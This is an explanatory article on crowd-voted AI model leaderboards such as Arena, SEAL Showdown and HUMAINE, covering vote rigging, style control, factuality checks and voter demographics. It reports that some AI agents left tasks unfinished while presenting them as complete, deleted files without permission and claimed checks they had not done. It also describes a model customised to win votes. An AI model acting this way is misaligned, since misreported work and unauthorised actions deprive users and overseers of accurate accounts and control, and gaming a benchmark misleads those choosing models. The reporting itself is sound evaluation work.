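Deliberate manipulation is an extreme form of bias, because every false vote pushes the same way. If 400 people decide a model's battles by coin toss, it will typically end up about ten wins above or below the 200 it should get, but if all 400 vote for it, it will end up 200 above. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, calculated that a few hundred new votes could raise a model's rank in a data set of about 1.7 million votes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated that altering an offline copy of the leaderboard would take roughly a thousand votes if the site had no defences. That team, which included Arena's current chief executive, Angelopoulos, worked with Arena's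 developers on protections that it says make an attack substantially more expensive. Neither study found that anyone had rigged the real leaderboard.

### Is there "no quality control"?

Arena's defences against bots and mass voting include bot protection, limits on how fast one user can vote and detection of malicious users, according to Huang, Nasr and colleagues. Human-verification tests and logins were being added when they wrote. But in October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes past the bot protection, all cast as ties to avoid favouring any model.

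Arena also discards conversations that would distort the count. In July 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it removed about 10% of votes because visitors had entered the same prompts very often, and less than 4% because the visitor had tried to find out which model was answering. Neither filter checks whether visitors read the answers.

The check closest to Surge AI's complaint looks for odd voters. Chiang and colleagues described an early version in Arena's founding paper. They calculated how unusual each vote was compared with earlier votes on the same two models, combined the results for each user, and flagged anyone whose record was too improbable. They tried this on 25 users they had picked by hand as anomalous, such as people who had typed "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal ones. At a strict setting, the test caught 13 of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged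 one normal user. At a looser setting, it caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight.

The trial gives little indication of whether the test would catch the voters Surge AI describes, who skim answers for two seconds. A person could ask sensible questions, click on an answer without reading it, and look nothing like the 25 anomalous users. The method is also weakest when two models are evenly matched, which is when Arena needs it most. Earlier votes then split about evenly and neither choice is unusual, so the test can't distinguish a random vote from a considered one.

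On 17 September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It described these users' votes as arbitrary and not based on the quality of the answers. The changelog doesn't explain the test or report how many users this affected. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently across all votes, and the rankings barely changed. That would be expected if the newly filtered votes were few or mostly random, but it provides no evidence about the votes that remained.

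Arena was already removing anomalous voters when Surge AI wrote that there was "no quality control". Surge AI's next claim, that nobody gets kicked off for repeatedly failing to spot hallucinations (false statements made up by an AI model), is consistent with everything Arena has published. Arena checks for voters who differ from the crowd, so people who share the crowd's weaknesses pass easily.

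Surge AI also dismisses Arena's statistical corrections as alchemy, an attempt at "conjuring rigorous evaluation out of garbage inputs". This is mistaken for random votes, because averaging many poor measurements into a good one is ordinary statistics and works as long as their errors cancel out. The criticism is stronger for biased votes, although Arena can correct for a bias if it can record the cause.

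In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from people who had come to chat with a model of their choice. It had been turning 10% of those chats into battles since March. LMArena's earlier argument that its votes come from real interest applies less clearly to these visitors, who hadn't come to vote, though they could skip the vote. Arena found that they favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using. Favouring the left mostly adds noise, as long as each model appears there equally often, but favouring the same company's models can help particular companies. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry calculation to estimate its effect and remove it from the scores. It could do this because it knows which answer was on the left and which company made each model. Arena can also count words, headings and bullet points, but it can't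 correct for accuracy in the same way because it has no record of which answer was true.

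## Why long and well-formatted answers win votes, and whether that can be corrected

Long answers with headings, bullet points and a cheerful tone tend to win votes on crowd-voted leaderboards. Arena and Scale AI have both measured this effect and subtract some of it from their scores with an adjustment called style control.

### Approval, engagement and correctness

An Arena vote records approval, meaning that one person preferred one answer to another. Engagement is how much attention a product holds, which companies usually measure by time spent and return visits. Correctness is whether the answer is true. The three often go together, because people tend to like accurate answers and return to products they like. But a false answer can win approval, and a pleasant chatbot can keep someone talking for hours without telling them anything useful.

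In *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), an episode of Lenny's Podcast, Surge AI's founder and chief executive, Edwin Chen, said the industry was teaching its models "to chase dopamine instead of truth" by putting approval and engagement ahead of correctness. He partly blamed Arena. He said the easiest way to climb its ranking is to add bold type, double the emojis and triple the length of the answers, even if the model starts getting things wrong. According to Chen, developers have to care about the ranking because business customers ask why they should buy a model that ranks only fifth. He also said researchers had told Surge AI that they could only get promoted by climbing the leaderboard.

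Chen also worried about engagement. When he worked on social media, he saw clickbait fill people's feeds whenever companies optimised for engagement. He fears that chatbots will go the same way by flattering people and prolonging conversations. Surge AI's blog post merges the two worries by introducing the case of Llama 4 Maverick with the words "When you optimize for engagement metrics, you get madness", although an Arena vote doesn't measure engagement.

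Arena gives a model little reward for holding a user's attention, because each battle earns one vote however long the chat lasts. Chen's worry about engagement applies better to developers' own apps, where developers can count return visits. But flattery that keeps people in an app may also win votes on Arena.

People can approve of an answer that doesn't serve them well, even when nothing in it is false. Chen said on Lenny's Podcast that he had spent 30 minutes with Anthropic's Claude on an email that didn't matter, and that he would rather have a model that told him to send it and move on. Voters in a blind comparison might well have preferred each more polished draft to the one before.

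### What length, formatting and tone are worth

The most striking figures on length come from Scale AI's Showdown ranking, which interrupts ordinary chats to ask users to compare answers. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, lost 20% and tied the rest. Excluding ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the time.

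Those are raw win rates, which would exaggerate the effect of length if better models also wrote longer answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Arena's first analysis of the question, accounted for this by estimating each model's strength and the effect of style together. It found that length mattered far more than formatting.

| Feature | Effect, all features together | Effect, length left out |
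|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Each number is the amount that one more unit of a feature adds to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of winning. If a unit is one standard deviation, as it usually is, an answer that is one unit longer beats an equally strong model's answer 56% of the time. An answer with one more unit of bold type wins only 50.5% of the time. Formatting appears to matter more when the analysis leaves out length, because long answers usually contain more formatting. Chen was right about length, but bold type seems to have little effect by itself.

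Small effects can still add up for a model with an unusual style. LMSYS recalculated the ranking with the effect of length removed, with the effect of formatting removed, and with both removed.

| Model | Original rank | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
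| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini, both small models, had tied for sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Removing the effect of style separated the three by up to 14 places. The result suited LMSYS, which had first asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. The top model stayed first, so style did not explain its position.

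In 2025 Arena extended the analysis to emojis and tone. It had an AI model classify the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thought this was probably because some people ask a chatbot to "roast" them. An insulting reply is a good answer to that request, so tone is sometimes part of what makes a reply good.

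Two older studies suggest that confidence also affects ratings, although it is harder to measure than emoji use. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), by Hosking and colleagues, found that raters noticed fewer factual errors when an answer sounded more assertive. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received higher ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

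More recently, Scale AI found that its users preferred answers that took longer to load. It suspects that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought. That would fit the French experiment described earlier, in which texts won more often when they appeared gradually. Because that experiment was randomised, it is stronger evidence than any of the figures on length. Scale AI and Arena only observed which answers won, so longer answers may have won because they were better.

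### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 showed how valuable these preferences could be to a developer. The version of Maverick competing on Arena differed from the one the public could download. It was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Arena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Surge AI gives an example of the result. When someone asked the model what time it was, it gave several bulleted options with bold text and emojis but no simple answer. A chatbot without access to a clock could have said so in one sentence.

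Arena responded on 8 April in a statement reproduced in Willison's *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”* (2025). It publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said it would add the downloadable version to the ranking. It also said that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena then updated its policies to prevent similar confusion.

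The released version of Maverick came last of the 13 models that Scale AI ranked on Showdown in September 2025, before any adjustment for style. Showdown has different users and models from Arena, so this result doesn't directly compare the released and customised versions. But it suggests that the released version had little appeal to voters, and that customisation helped Maverick on Arena.

When Arena adjusted for formatting, emojis and tone together, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. But the 2024 version of style control covered only length, headings, bold type and lists, and Arena published its adjustment for emojis and tone after Maverick had competed. A developer can therefore gain votes from any appealing feature that Arena does not yet measure.

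### How style control works

Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model, which otherwise explains every vote by the difference between two strengths, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(a − b) + γ·d]))

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as the number of extra tokens in A's answer. The number γ (gamma) is how much each unit of that difference adds to the log-odds of A winning. With several style features, each has its own γ. Arena chooses the strengths and γ values that together make the recorded votes most likely, then ranks the models by strength alone. The adjusted scores estimate how often A would win if the two answers had the same style.

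Suppose A wins 60% of its battles against B, and its answers are always 500 tokens longer. Its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. If 1,000 extra tokens add 0.5 to the log-odds, 500 tokens add 0.25, which leaves:

0.405 − 0.25 = 0.155

Converting this back to a probability gives A an adjusted win rate of about 54%. On Arena's scale, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 27.

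If A's answers are always 500 tokens longer than B's, nobody can tell from their battles whether A wins because it is stronger or because it writes more. The estimate of γ has to come from other battles, in which the gap in length varies. If a model tends to beat the same opponent more often when its answer is 800 tokens longer than when it is 200 tokens longer, the calculation attributes the difference to length.

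The value of 0.5 in this example is realistic, since Scale AI's raw win rates of 67% and 20% imply that 1,000 extra tokens add about 0.6 to the log-odds. The same figure allows a rough test of Chen's claim about tripling the length of answers. Answers in Arena's founding data averaged 269 tokens, so tripling them would add 538. At 0.6 per 1,000 tokens, a model that was level with its rivals would then win 58% of its battles and lead them by about 56 points, more than twice the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard. The true gain would probably be smaller, because some long answers win on merit, but without style control developers have an obvious incentive to make answers longer.

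Scale AI measures the difference in length between two answers as the plain difference in tokens, while for Arena, LMSYS divided that difference by the answers' combined length. Twenty extra tokens hardly matter in a 500-token answer, but they double a 20-token one. Dividing by the combined length gives 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

The basic style-control calculation assumes that extra length is worth the same for every model and every kind of question. In August 2025, Arena found that this didn't hold for web-search answers, where style affected votes differently than in ordinary chat. It returned the search ranking to the plain Bradley–Terry model while it studied the difference. By April 2026, Arena was publishing its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers could see how much the adjustment changed them.

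Developers have used the same idea to correct AI judges. AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI model compares answers, was known to favour long ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Closer agreement with Arena's human voters doesn't show whether those voters were right.

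### From first place to twelfth

How a leaderboard adjusts its votes can matter more than who casts them. In its November 2025 update to *SEAL Showdown*, Scale AI ranked 22 models on the same votes with and without style control.

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 1 |
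| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 21 |
| o3 | 17 | 11 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from a tie for first place to twelfth. Scale AI's September report helps explain the drop, as it found that the Gemini models wrote the longest answers of any tested. At that time, adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth, while adjusting for formatting alone left it first. OpenAI's o3 gained from adjusting for formatting because it often returned plain text, which Showdown's users disliked.

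Both of Gemini's ranks are useful. The unadjusted ranking better shows which model these users would choose as it comes, since style is part of every answer they receive. The adjusted ranking is more useful to someone who wants to know which model is more capable, or who plans to ask for short answers anyway. Companies that advertise their place on a leaderboard rarely explain which ranking they mean.

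Style doesn't explain every surprising result. GPT-5 did well on capability tests but poorly on Showdown. With style control, it ranked 14th at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Without style control, Scale AI found the same preference for lower effort. Either these users valued something the style measures missed, or the extra reasoning didn't help with their questions.

### Is it alchemy?

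Surge AI dismisses Arena's corrections as alchemy and writes that Arena's leaders "admit their workers prefer emojis and length over substance". That overstates the admission. Arena has said that style strongly affects votes and that emotional answers often beat neutral ones, but its analyses don't compare the effect of style with that of substance.

Style control removes much of the reward for padding an answer, but it can't correct for voters who didn't check the facts. If the false answer about cake pans had the same length and formatting as the correct answer it beat, d would be zero, and the vote would count in full for the model that was wrong. If the false answer was longer, style control would attribute part of its win to length, but it wouldn't turn the vote into a win for the correct answer.

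Style control can also deduct too much. An answer may be long because it includes a worked solution or a warning that the reader needs. In the earlier example, style control took 0.25 from A's log-odds for its extra 500 tokens. If voters gave half that credit for useful detail, the deduction should have been 0.125 and A's adjusted win rate 57% instead of 54%. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, giving the example of a model that reasons through a question step by step, which can make the answer both longer and better.

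Scale AI's adjustment for loading time carries the same risk. Some versions of Claude "think" before answering, which makes them slower. They beat the faster versions on difficult prompts, so the extra time produced better answers there. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. Scale AI concedes that its model may leave out other causes of the preference for slow answers.

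Randomised trials could show how much of the effect is bias, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run some. Formatting would be easy to test, because a site could show some visitors an answer with bold type and others the same words without it. Length is harder to test, because making an answer much longer changes what it tells the reader. The best available way to judge whether long answers deserve their votes is to check whether their claims are true.

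### Checking the facts directly

In July 2026 Arena began ranking models on factuality. It takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into separate claims, and keeps those that can be checked on the web. AI agents with search access then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The model whose claims have the higher average probability wins that battle on factuality, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win.

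Arena had checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles by the launch. In ordinary text battles, answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors fell at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50). Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share is likely lower, but it would still be high enough that voters who check nothing must often reward false statements.

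Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' scores from votes and their scores for factuality, and described the two as largely unrelated. This supports Surge AI's view that votes are a poor guide to truth. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the leaderboard rewards "hallucination-plus-formatting" over accuracy, because then the most popular models should tend to be the least accurate. Voters could still have that preference, but it would be hard to detect if more capable models are both more likeable and more accurate for other reasons.

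Most of the top models lose points as factuality gets more weight. Some decline is expected, since the leaders on one measure usually rank lower on any other measure only weakly related to it. The differences between developers are more informative. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models mostly rise or hold steady, while the Claude and Gemini models fall or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fall sharply.

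The combined ranking gives factuality a weight of 25% and votes 75%. With only two models, the combined win rate is the weighted average of the two win rates. A model that wins 60% of votes would stay ahead unless its win rate on factuality fell below 20%:

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50

A model that wins only 51% of votes would fall behind if its win rate on factuality dropped below 47%. The weight given to factuality therefore matters most near the top of the ranking, where the gaps are small. Arena says this weight is enough to keep an inaccurate model out of first place.

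However, Arena's *How to See AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes this adjustment as a setting that users have to switch on in the text and search rankings, with a weight they can't change. It says the weight is modest because the checks are "very pedantic". In the factuality comparison, an answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, so a model could avoid losing by making no claims. Arena relies on the human votes to penalise such answers.

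Averaging the claims creates a different loophole. Suppose an answer about cake pans makes one false claim about their size and nine true but unimportant claims about baking. If the agents judged every claim correctly, the answer would score roughly 90% and lose only narrowly to one whose claims were all true, although the baker would still have the wrong pan. Padding can therefore protect a false answer even under a system meant to expose it, unless Arena gives more weight to important claims.

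AI checkers have biases too. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. Checking each claim against outside sources should leave less room for this bias than judging whole answers. Arena has also moved towards judging whole answers by machine. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), in July it launched AutoEvals, which ranks models with reward models, AI systems that predict which answers people will like. Arena built these from millions of its users' preferences, so they are likely to learn the crowd's taste for long answers unless Arena corrects for it.

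### When the model does the work

Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software or analysing files. It assigns models to sessions at random and compares how the sessions turn out, instead of using blind votes on pairs of answers. The random assignment prevents a model from gaining by attracting easier tasks or more generous users.

The original version combined five measures, and Arena took three of them from users' reactions:

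- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether the user praised the work more often than they complained;
- whether the user accepted the agent's attempts to follow corrections.

The other two, taken from the computer's records, were how many attempts an agent needed to recover from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist. Arena called the second fault "tool hallucination", which is easy to confuse with the false statements Surge AI complains about. An agent could invent facts throughout a report without ever calling a nonexistent tool.

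The success measure therefore still depends on users' approval, though that approval is often better informed. Users can open a website they asked for and see whether it works, but to check an answer about when Dorothy says a line, they have to look it up. Agents can still fool people about work that is hard to inspect. Arena found that some agents left part of a task unfinished and presented it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may well mark the task as a success.

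Arena's Alignment Index, launched on 8 October, addresses that problem more directly. It measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, in which an agent misrepresents its work as finished. The first edition compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Arena reported that newer generations did better, but that even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have done checks they hadn't.

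Arena revised its agent measures again on 18 November. Four days later, the menu beside Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) listed separate rankings for alignment, task outcome, steering and tool use. These measures partly meet Surge AI's demand for accountability, because a model can now rank lower for conduct that a user did not notice. But they apply to agents, and Surge AI found its errors in ordinary chat. For chat, the factuality ranking addresses the objection more directly, but Arena launched it as an option that readers must find under "Show Filters" and then "Corrections".

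## Whether the voters represent the people who use AI

Arena can adjust its scores for the length of an answer by counting words, but it has published nothing that would let anyone adjust them for its voters' age, education or occupation. Scale AI and Prolific's main objection is this lack of demographic information, and they worry more about who votes than about how carefully they vote.

Gu (2025) announced a rival ranking from Scale AI in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* and wrote that the most popular leaderboards rely heavily on hobbyists and usually capture little about who votes or why. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), at Prolific, objected in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that Arena's voters are anonymous and self-selected, that they often judge after too little conversation, and that a single vote doesn't show what people liked about an answer.

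Self-selected voters distort a ranking only if they prefer different models from other people who use AI. For example, enthusiasts who enjoy trying to trick chatbots with riddles might rank models differently from people who want help with a letter to their landlord.

### What Arena has published about its voters

Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, wrote in 2024 that they expected its users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers", and that this might bias the results. Arena now describes its voters as a diverse global community, from AI enthusiasts and students to everyday users, but gives no numbers. It also tells visitors that voting more makes the leaderboard more "reliable and representative", but more votes from engineers wouldn't make the voters more like the public.

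Arena's public data describe the prompts in detail but contain little information about the voters. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations held between April and July 2025. The prompts were in more than 100 languages, with slightly over half in English, and about a third were classified as hard. The main fields in each record cover the conversation, the vote and the type of prompt, but not the voter's age, country or job.

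An earlier public log, covering 2023 and 2024, did let researchers recognise repeat voters by a coded version of their network address. Chen and colleagues counted 491,867 coded addresses across about 1.8 million battles, an average of fewer than four votes per address. But the most active 1% of addresses accounted for 22% of the votes in the part of the data they analysed. These figures are approximate because everyone at a university may share one address and one person may vote from several.

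*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economist's study of Arena votes, describes the site's users as a specialised group that includes researchers, engineers and early adopters. Their prompts fit that description. In the summer of 2024, 25% of Arena's English battles were about mathematics or coding, compared with 12% of ChatGPT conversations. By mid-2025 both shares had fallen, to 17% and 5%, but Arena's had gone from about twice ChatGPT's to more than three times as large.

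The mix of prompts is fairly easy to correct. Caoui reweighted the topics to match those on ChatGPT, which doesn't require knowing who wrote each prompt. But reweighting topics doesn't help if an engineer and a retired teacher would choose different answers to the same question, and Arena's data can't show whether they would.

### Asking for votes in the middle of a chat

Scale AI's ranking, SEAL Showdown, collects votes inside a chat app that gives people free access to models from many companies. Users choose which model to talk to and what to talk about. Occasionally the app offers them a comparison, which they can skip before seeing either answer. If they accept, the model they have been using and another model answer the prompt anonymously. The user can choose either answer, "both good" or "both bad". The app then reveals the names, continues the conversation from the winning answer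 and suggests switching to the winner.

Showdown's users are usually trying to get something done, which gives it an advantage over a site that people visit to compare models. However, one of the two models is always the user's own choice, which creates a new problem because a user who likes its manner may recognise it. Scale AI includes a term in its Bradley–Terry calculation to allow for this.

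At launch, the voters were contributors on Outlier, the platform Scale AI uses to find people to write and grade training data. Gu says this lets the company verify their country, education, profession, language and age. Scale AI limits each person to one account.

Scale AI sells paid annotation, but it doesn't pay for votes on Showdown. Gu told reporters that participation was "voluntary and unpaid" and that contributors saw the free access as a perk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Surge AI's complaint that unpaid volunteers have no reason to be thoughtful also applies to Showdown. Its voters are also self-selected at two stages, because they chose to sign up with Scale AI and then chose to vote.

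### Testing the word "representative"

Gu promised "representative rankings from a global user base". Showdown's users come from more than 100 countries, but they are far from a cross-section of the public. Scale AI reports that 88.6% have a college degree and only 5.1% have no more than a high school education. Scale AI sorted people by their résumés, and its "college" group consists of people still enrolled, so the 88.6% is better read as the share who have been to university or are there now. The 56.6% with "an advanced or professional degree" also include people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job.

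The users are also young. Their median age is 31, 58.2% are under 35, and 7.4% are 55 or older. An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B among people under 35, half among those aged 35 to 54, and 40% among older people. With Showdown's mix of ages, A wins overall:

0.582 × 60% + 0.344 × 50% + 0.074 × 40% = 55%

If these groups made up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, A would win only 49%. The same opinions would put A clearly ahead in one ranking and slightly behind in the other. Showdown records the ages Scale AI would need to correct for this, but its published method doesn't include such a correction.

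On language and subject matter, Showdown looks surprisingly similar to the site it was meant to improve on.

| | Arena, April to July 2025 | Showdown, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in English | 52.5% | 64.8% |
| Number of languages | Over 100 | 70 |
| Coding prompts | 13.1% | 12.4% |
| Mathematics (Arena) or reasoning (Showdown) | 4.1% | 4.0% |

The figures for what people asked about are similar on Arena and Showdown, but this may be partly luck, because they come from different classifiers and Arena's cover only English battles. Still, they don't support the idea that Arena's visitors were preoccupied with technical puzzles while Showdown's users asked about ordinary life. Arena's crowd was also more varied in language than Showdown's.

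Scale AI's Showdown does better at limiting the influence of its most active voters. About 60% of its users took part in three battles or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 battles cast 95.3% of the votes. Scale AI concludes that its voters are casual users, with no strong skew towards enthusiasts. The low number of votes per person is weak evidence of that, because the app decides how often to offer a battle. Its later voice version offers one on fewer than 5% of prompts.

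### What Scale AI learned from knowing its voters

Because Scale AI knows who its voters are, it can publish separate rankings for different groups. Gu reported that ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude for first on the other continents. Gemini was also part of that tie in Africa and Oceania, and it tied for first among people over 50.

Some of these ties may only reflect a shortage of votes. Like Arena, Showdown lets models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap. An extra model tied for first among users in Africa, users in Oceania and older users, and all three groups are small. Africa supplies 8.6% of users and Oceania 2.1%. Small samples would be likely to produce such ties even if everybody had the same preferences.

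Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of real differences in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*. They found that knowing a voter's profession improved predictions of votes in 108,176 battles by more than chance could plausibly explain, even after they accounted for the topic of the prompt. With so many battles, a test like this can detect differences too small to matter to most readers. But in 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers gave all four versions of Claude 4.5 higher scores than other people did.

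Arena ranks models on prompts associated with particular occupations, and since November 2025 it has also had an expert ranking. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, the expert ranking uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. But people outside an occupation can also write prompts about it. In Scale AI's app, legal professionals wrote only 3.7% of the legal prompts, and healthcare professionals wrote 11% of the health prompts. Even in technology, professionals wrote only 30%. If Arena's visitors are similar, its ranking for legal prompts mostly reflects the preferences of people without legal training.

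Professionals also ask different questions from other people. Scale AI's classifier rated 61.2% of the health prompts from healthcare professionals as highly difficult. These professionals asked about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while other people asked about sleep, exercise and skin conditions. A hospital can't assume that a model popular for questions about sleep or exercise will be good at questions about surgery.

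Showdown had collected more than 29 million prompts from over 300,000 users by March 2026, according to *Voice Showdown* (Gu, Gosai and Siegel, 2026). In late May the home page of Scale Labs, the company's research arm, listed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 among four models tied for first. A version of GPT-5.5 dated 23 April already had 8,900 votes, so the company was still adding new models.

However, the voters may be changing. In March, Scale AI opened a public waiting list for the chat app. People who join for free access to the latest models could well resemble Arena's visitors, and Scale AI may not have their résumés.

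### Prolific's paid panels

Prolific instead recruited people to fit a plan. Banks announced its April 2025 leaderboard, a partnership with the AI benchmarking group MLCommons. A panel of about 500 Americans tried the models on tasks such as planning a week's meals, following up on a job application and getting an explanation of day trading.

Petrova and colleagues describe what appears to be the pilot study for HUMAINE, Prolific's later ranking. Its 514 participants gave each model 30 ratings, covering qualities such as accuracy, tone and transparency. The researchers checked which ratings rose and fell together. Scores for getting the task done and for reasoning were so closely related that the researchers couldn't separate them statistically, and the 30 ratings reduced to four broad ones. Participants didn't seem to make fine distinctions, and someone who likes an answer may rate it higher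 on everything. A longer questionnaire therefore doesn't necessarily reveal more about why people preferred a model.

HUMAINE participants compare models on those four broad qualities and judge the overall winner. Prolific recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, paid them £9 an hour and aimed to fill 22 demographic groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in each country. Participants chose their own topic and typed each message once, and two unnamed models replied side by side. They had to exchange at least three rounds of messages before judging. Caoui puts the average on Arena at 1.3 rounds.

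An AI model checked for one-word messages, copied text and abrupt changes of subject. It warned people who put in little effort, and Prolific removed anyone who received three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample. Because the model checked what participants typed, it could detect someone who wasn't trying to hold a conversation, but not whether they had read both replies or checked a claim.

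The study produced 119,890 judgements. At five per comparison, that is just under 24,000 comparisons, or about one for each participant, so a few people could not cast many of the votes. The task typically took 15 minutes, so each comparison cost about £2.25 in pay and the whole study cost roughly £54,000. At that rate, the 82 million votes that Arena had reported by June 2026 would have cost about £185 million.

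### How HUMAINE turns answers into a ranking

HUMAINE extends the Bradley–Terry model in two ways, by giving ties their own probability and by letting a model's strength vary with who is judging. The chance that model A wins is:

P(A wins) = exp(η) / (exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν)

Here η (eta) is A's advantage over B for a particular participant. It is the difference between the models' general strengths, adjusted for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. ν (nu) measures how readily people call a tie on that question. The fraction gives the chance of a tie when its numerator is ν, and the chance that B wins when its numerator is exp(−η). If two models are equal, η is zero, and 10% of comparisons end in a tie when ν is 0.22, compared with 65% when ν is 3.7.

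When a group has made only a few judgements, its apparent preference may be due to chance. The calculation therefore pulls the adjustments towards zero unless there are consistent differences in the data, for example between age groups. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the company's own account of the project, compares this to a volume control. In the last step, post-stratification, the researchers average the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the US and UK census populations.

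This correction works only for the characteristics that Prolific used. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance the sample by education or income. They also did not balance it by familiarity with technology, although Prolific criticises open platforms for having too many tech-savvy voters. People who sign up for paid online studies are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age. Giving more weight to the panel's older members doesn't make them representative of older people who would never join a panel.

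The calculation also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics can be added together. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates and found combinations in the UK that differed from what adding the effects would predict by up to 8.5 percentage points. Some UK combinations had very few people, such as the 26 participants who were both Black and supporters of Reform UK.

### Age matters more than ethnicity or politics

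Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among 28 models, and the researchers estimated a 95.6% probability that it was the best. They also measured how far, on average, models' ranks within each demographic group differed from their overall ranks.

| Groups compared by | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium shows the effect of age most clearly. It ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in Britain it ranked second and tenth with the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people, ranking first among them in both countries.

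Part of this movement is probably chance. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or only about 130 to 190 per model. A win rate based on that many has a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, enough to move a model several places where scores are close. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The hierarchical model reduces this noise by pooling data across groups, but can't remove it. But chance should affect the ethnic and political groups too, so it is unlikely to explain why models moved about twice as far with age.

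The results support Prolific's argument that a crowd with the wrong mix of ages can rank models in the wrong order, but they give less support to the idea that it would pick the wrong top model. Prolific itself says the demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking. A less balanced panel might therefore have given the same answer to a reader who wants the best model for most people, but perhaps not to one choosing between the models in fifth and tenth place.

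Prolific continues to add models. A version of Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* from May 2026 gives Gemini 3 Pro as the overall leader.

### Why most judgements about safety are ties

Participants named an overall winner in 90% of comparisons, but when they judged "trust, ethics and safety", 65% of their answers were ties. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little evidence for judging safety. The second explanation fits the topics better, because most conversations (71.5%) were requests for information and sport was one of the most common subjects. Two models can give equally harmless summaries of a football season even if only one would refuse to explain how to make a poison.

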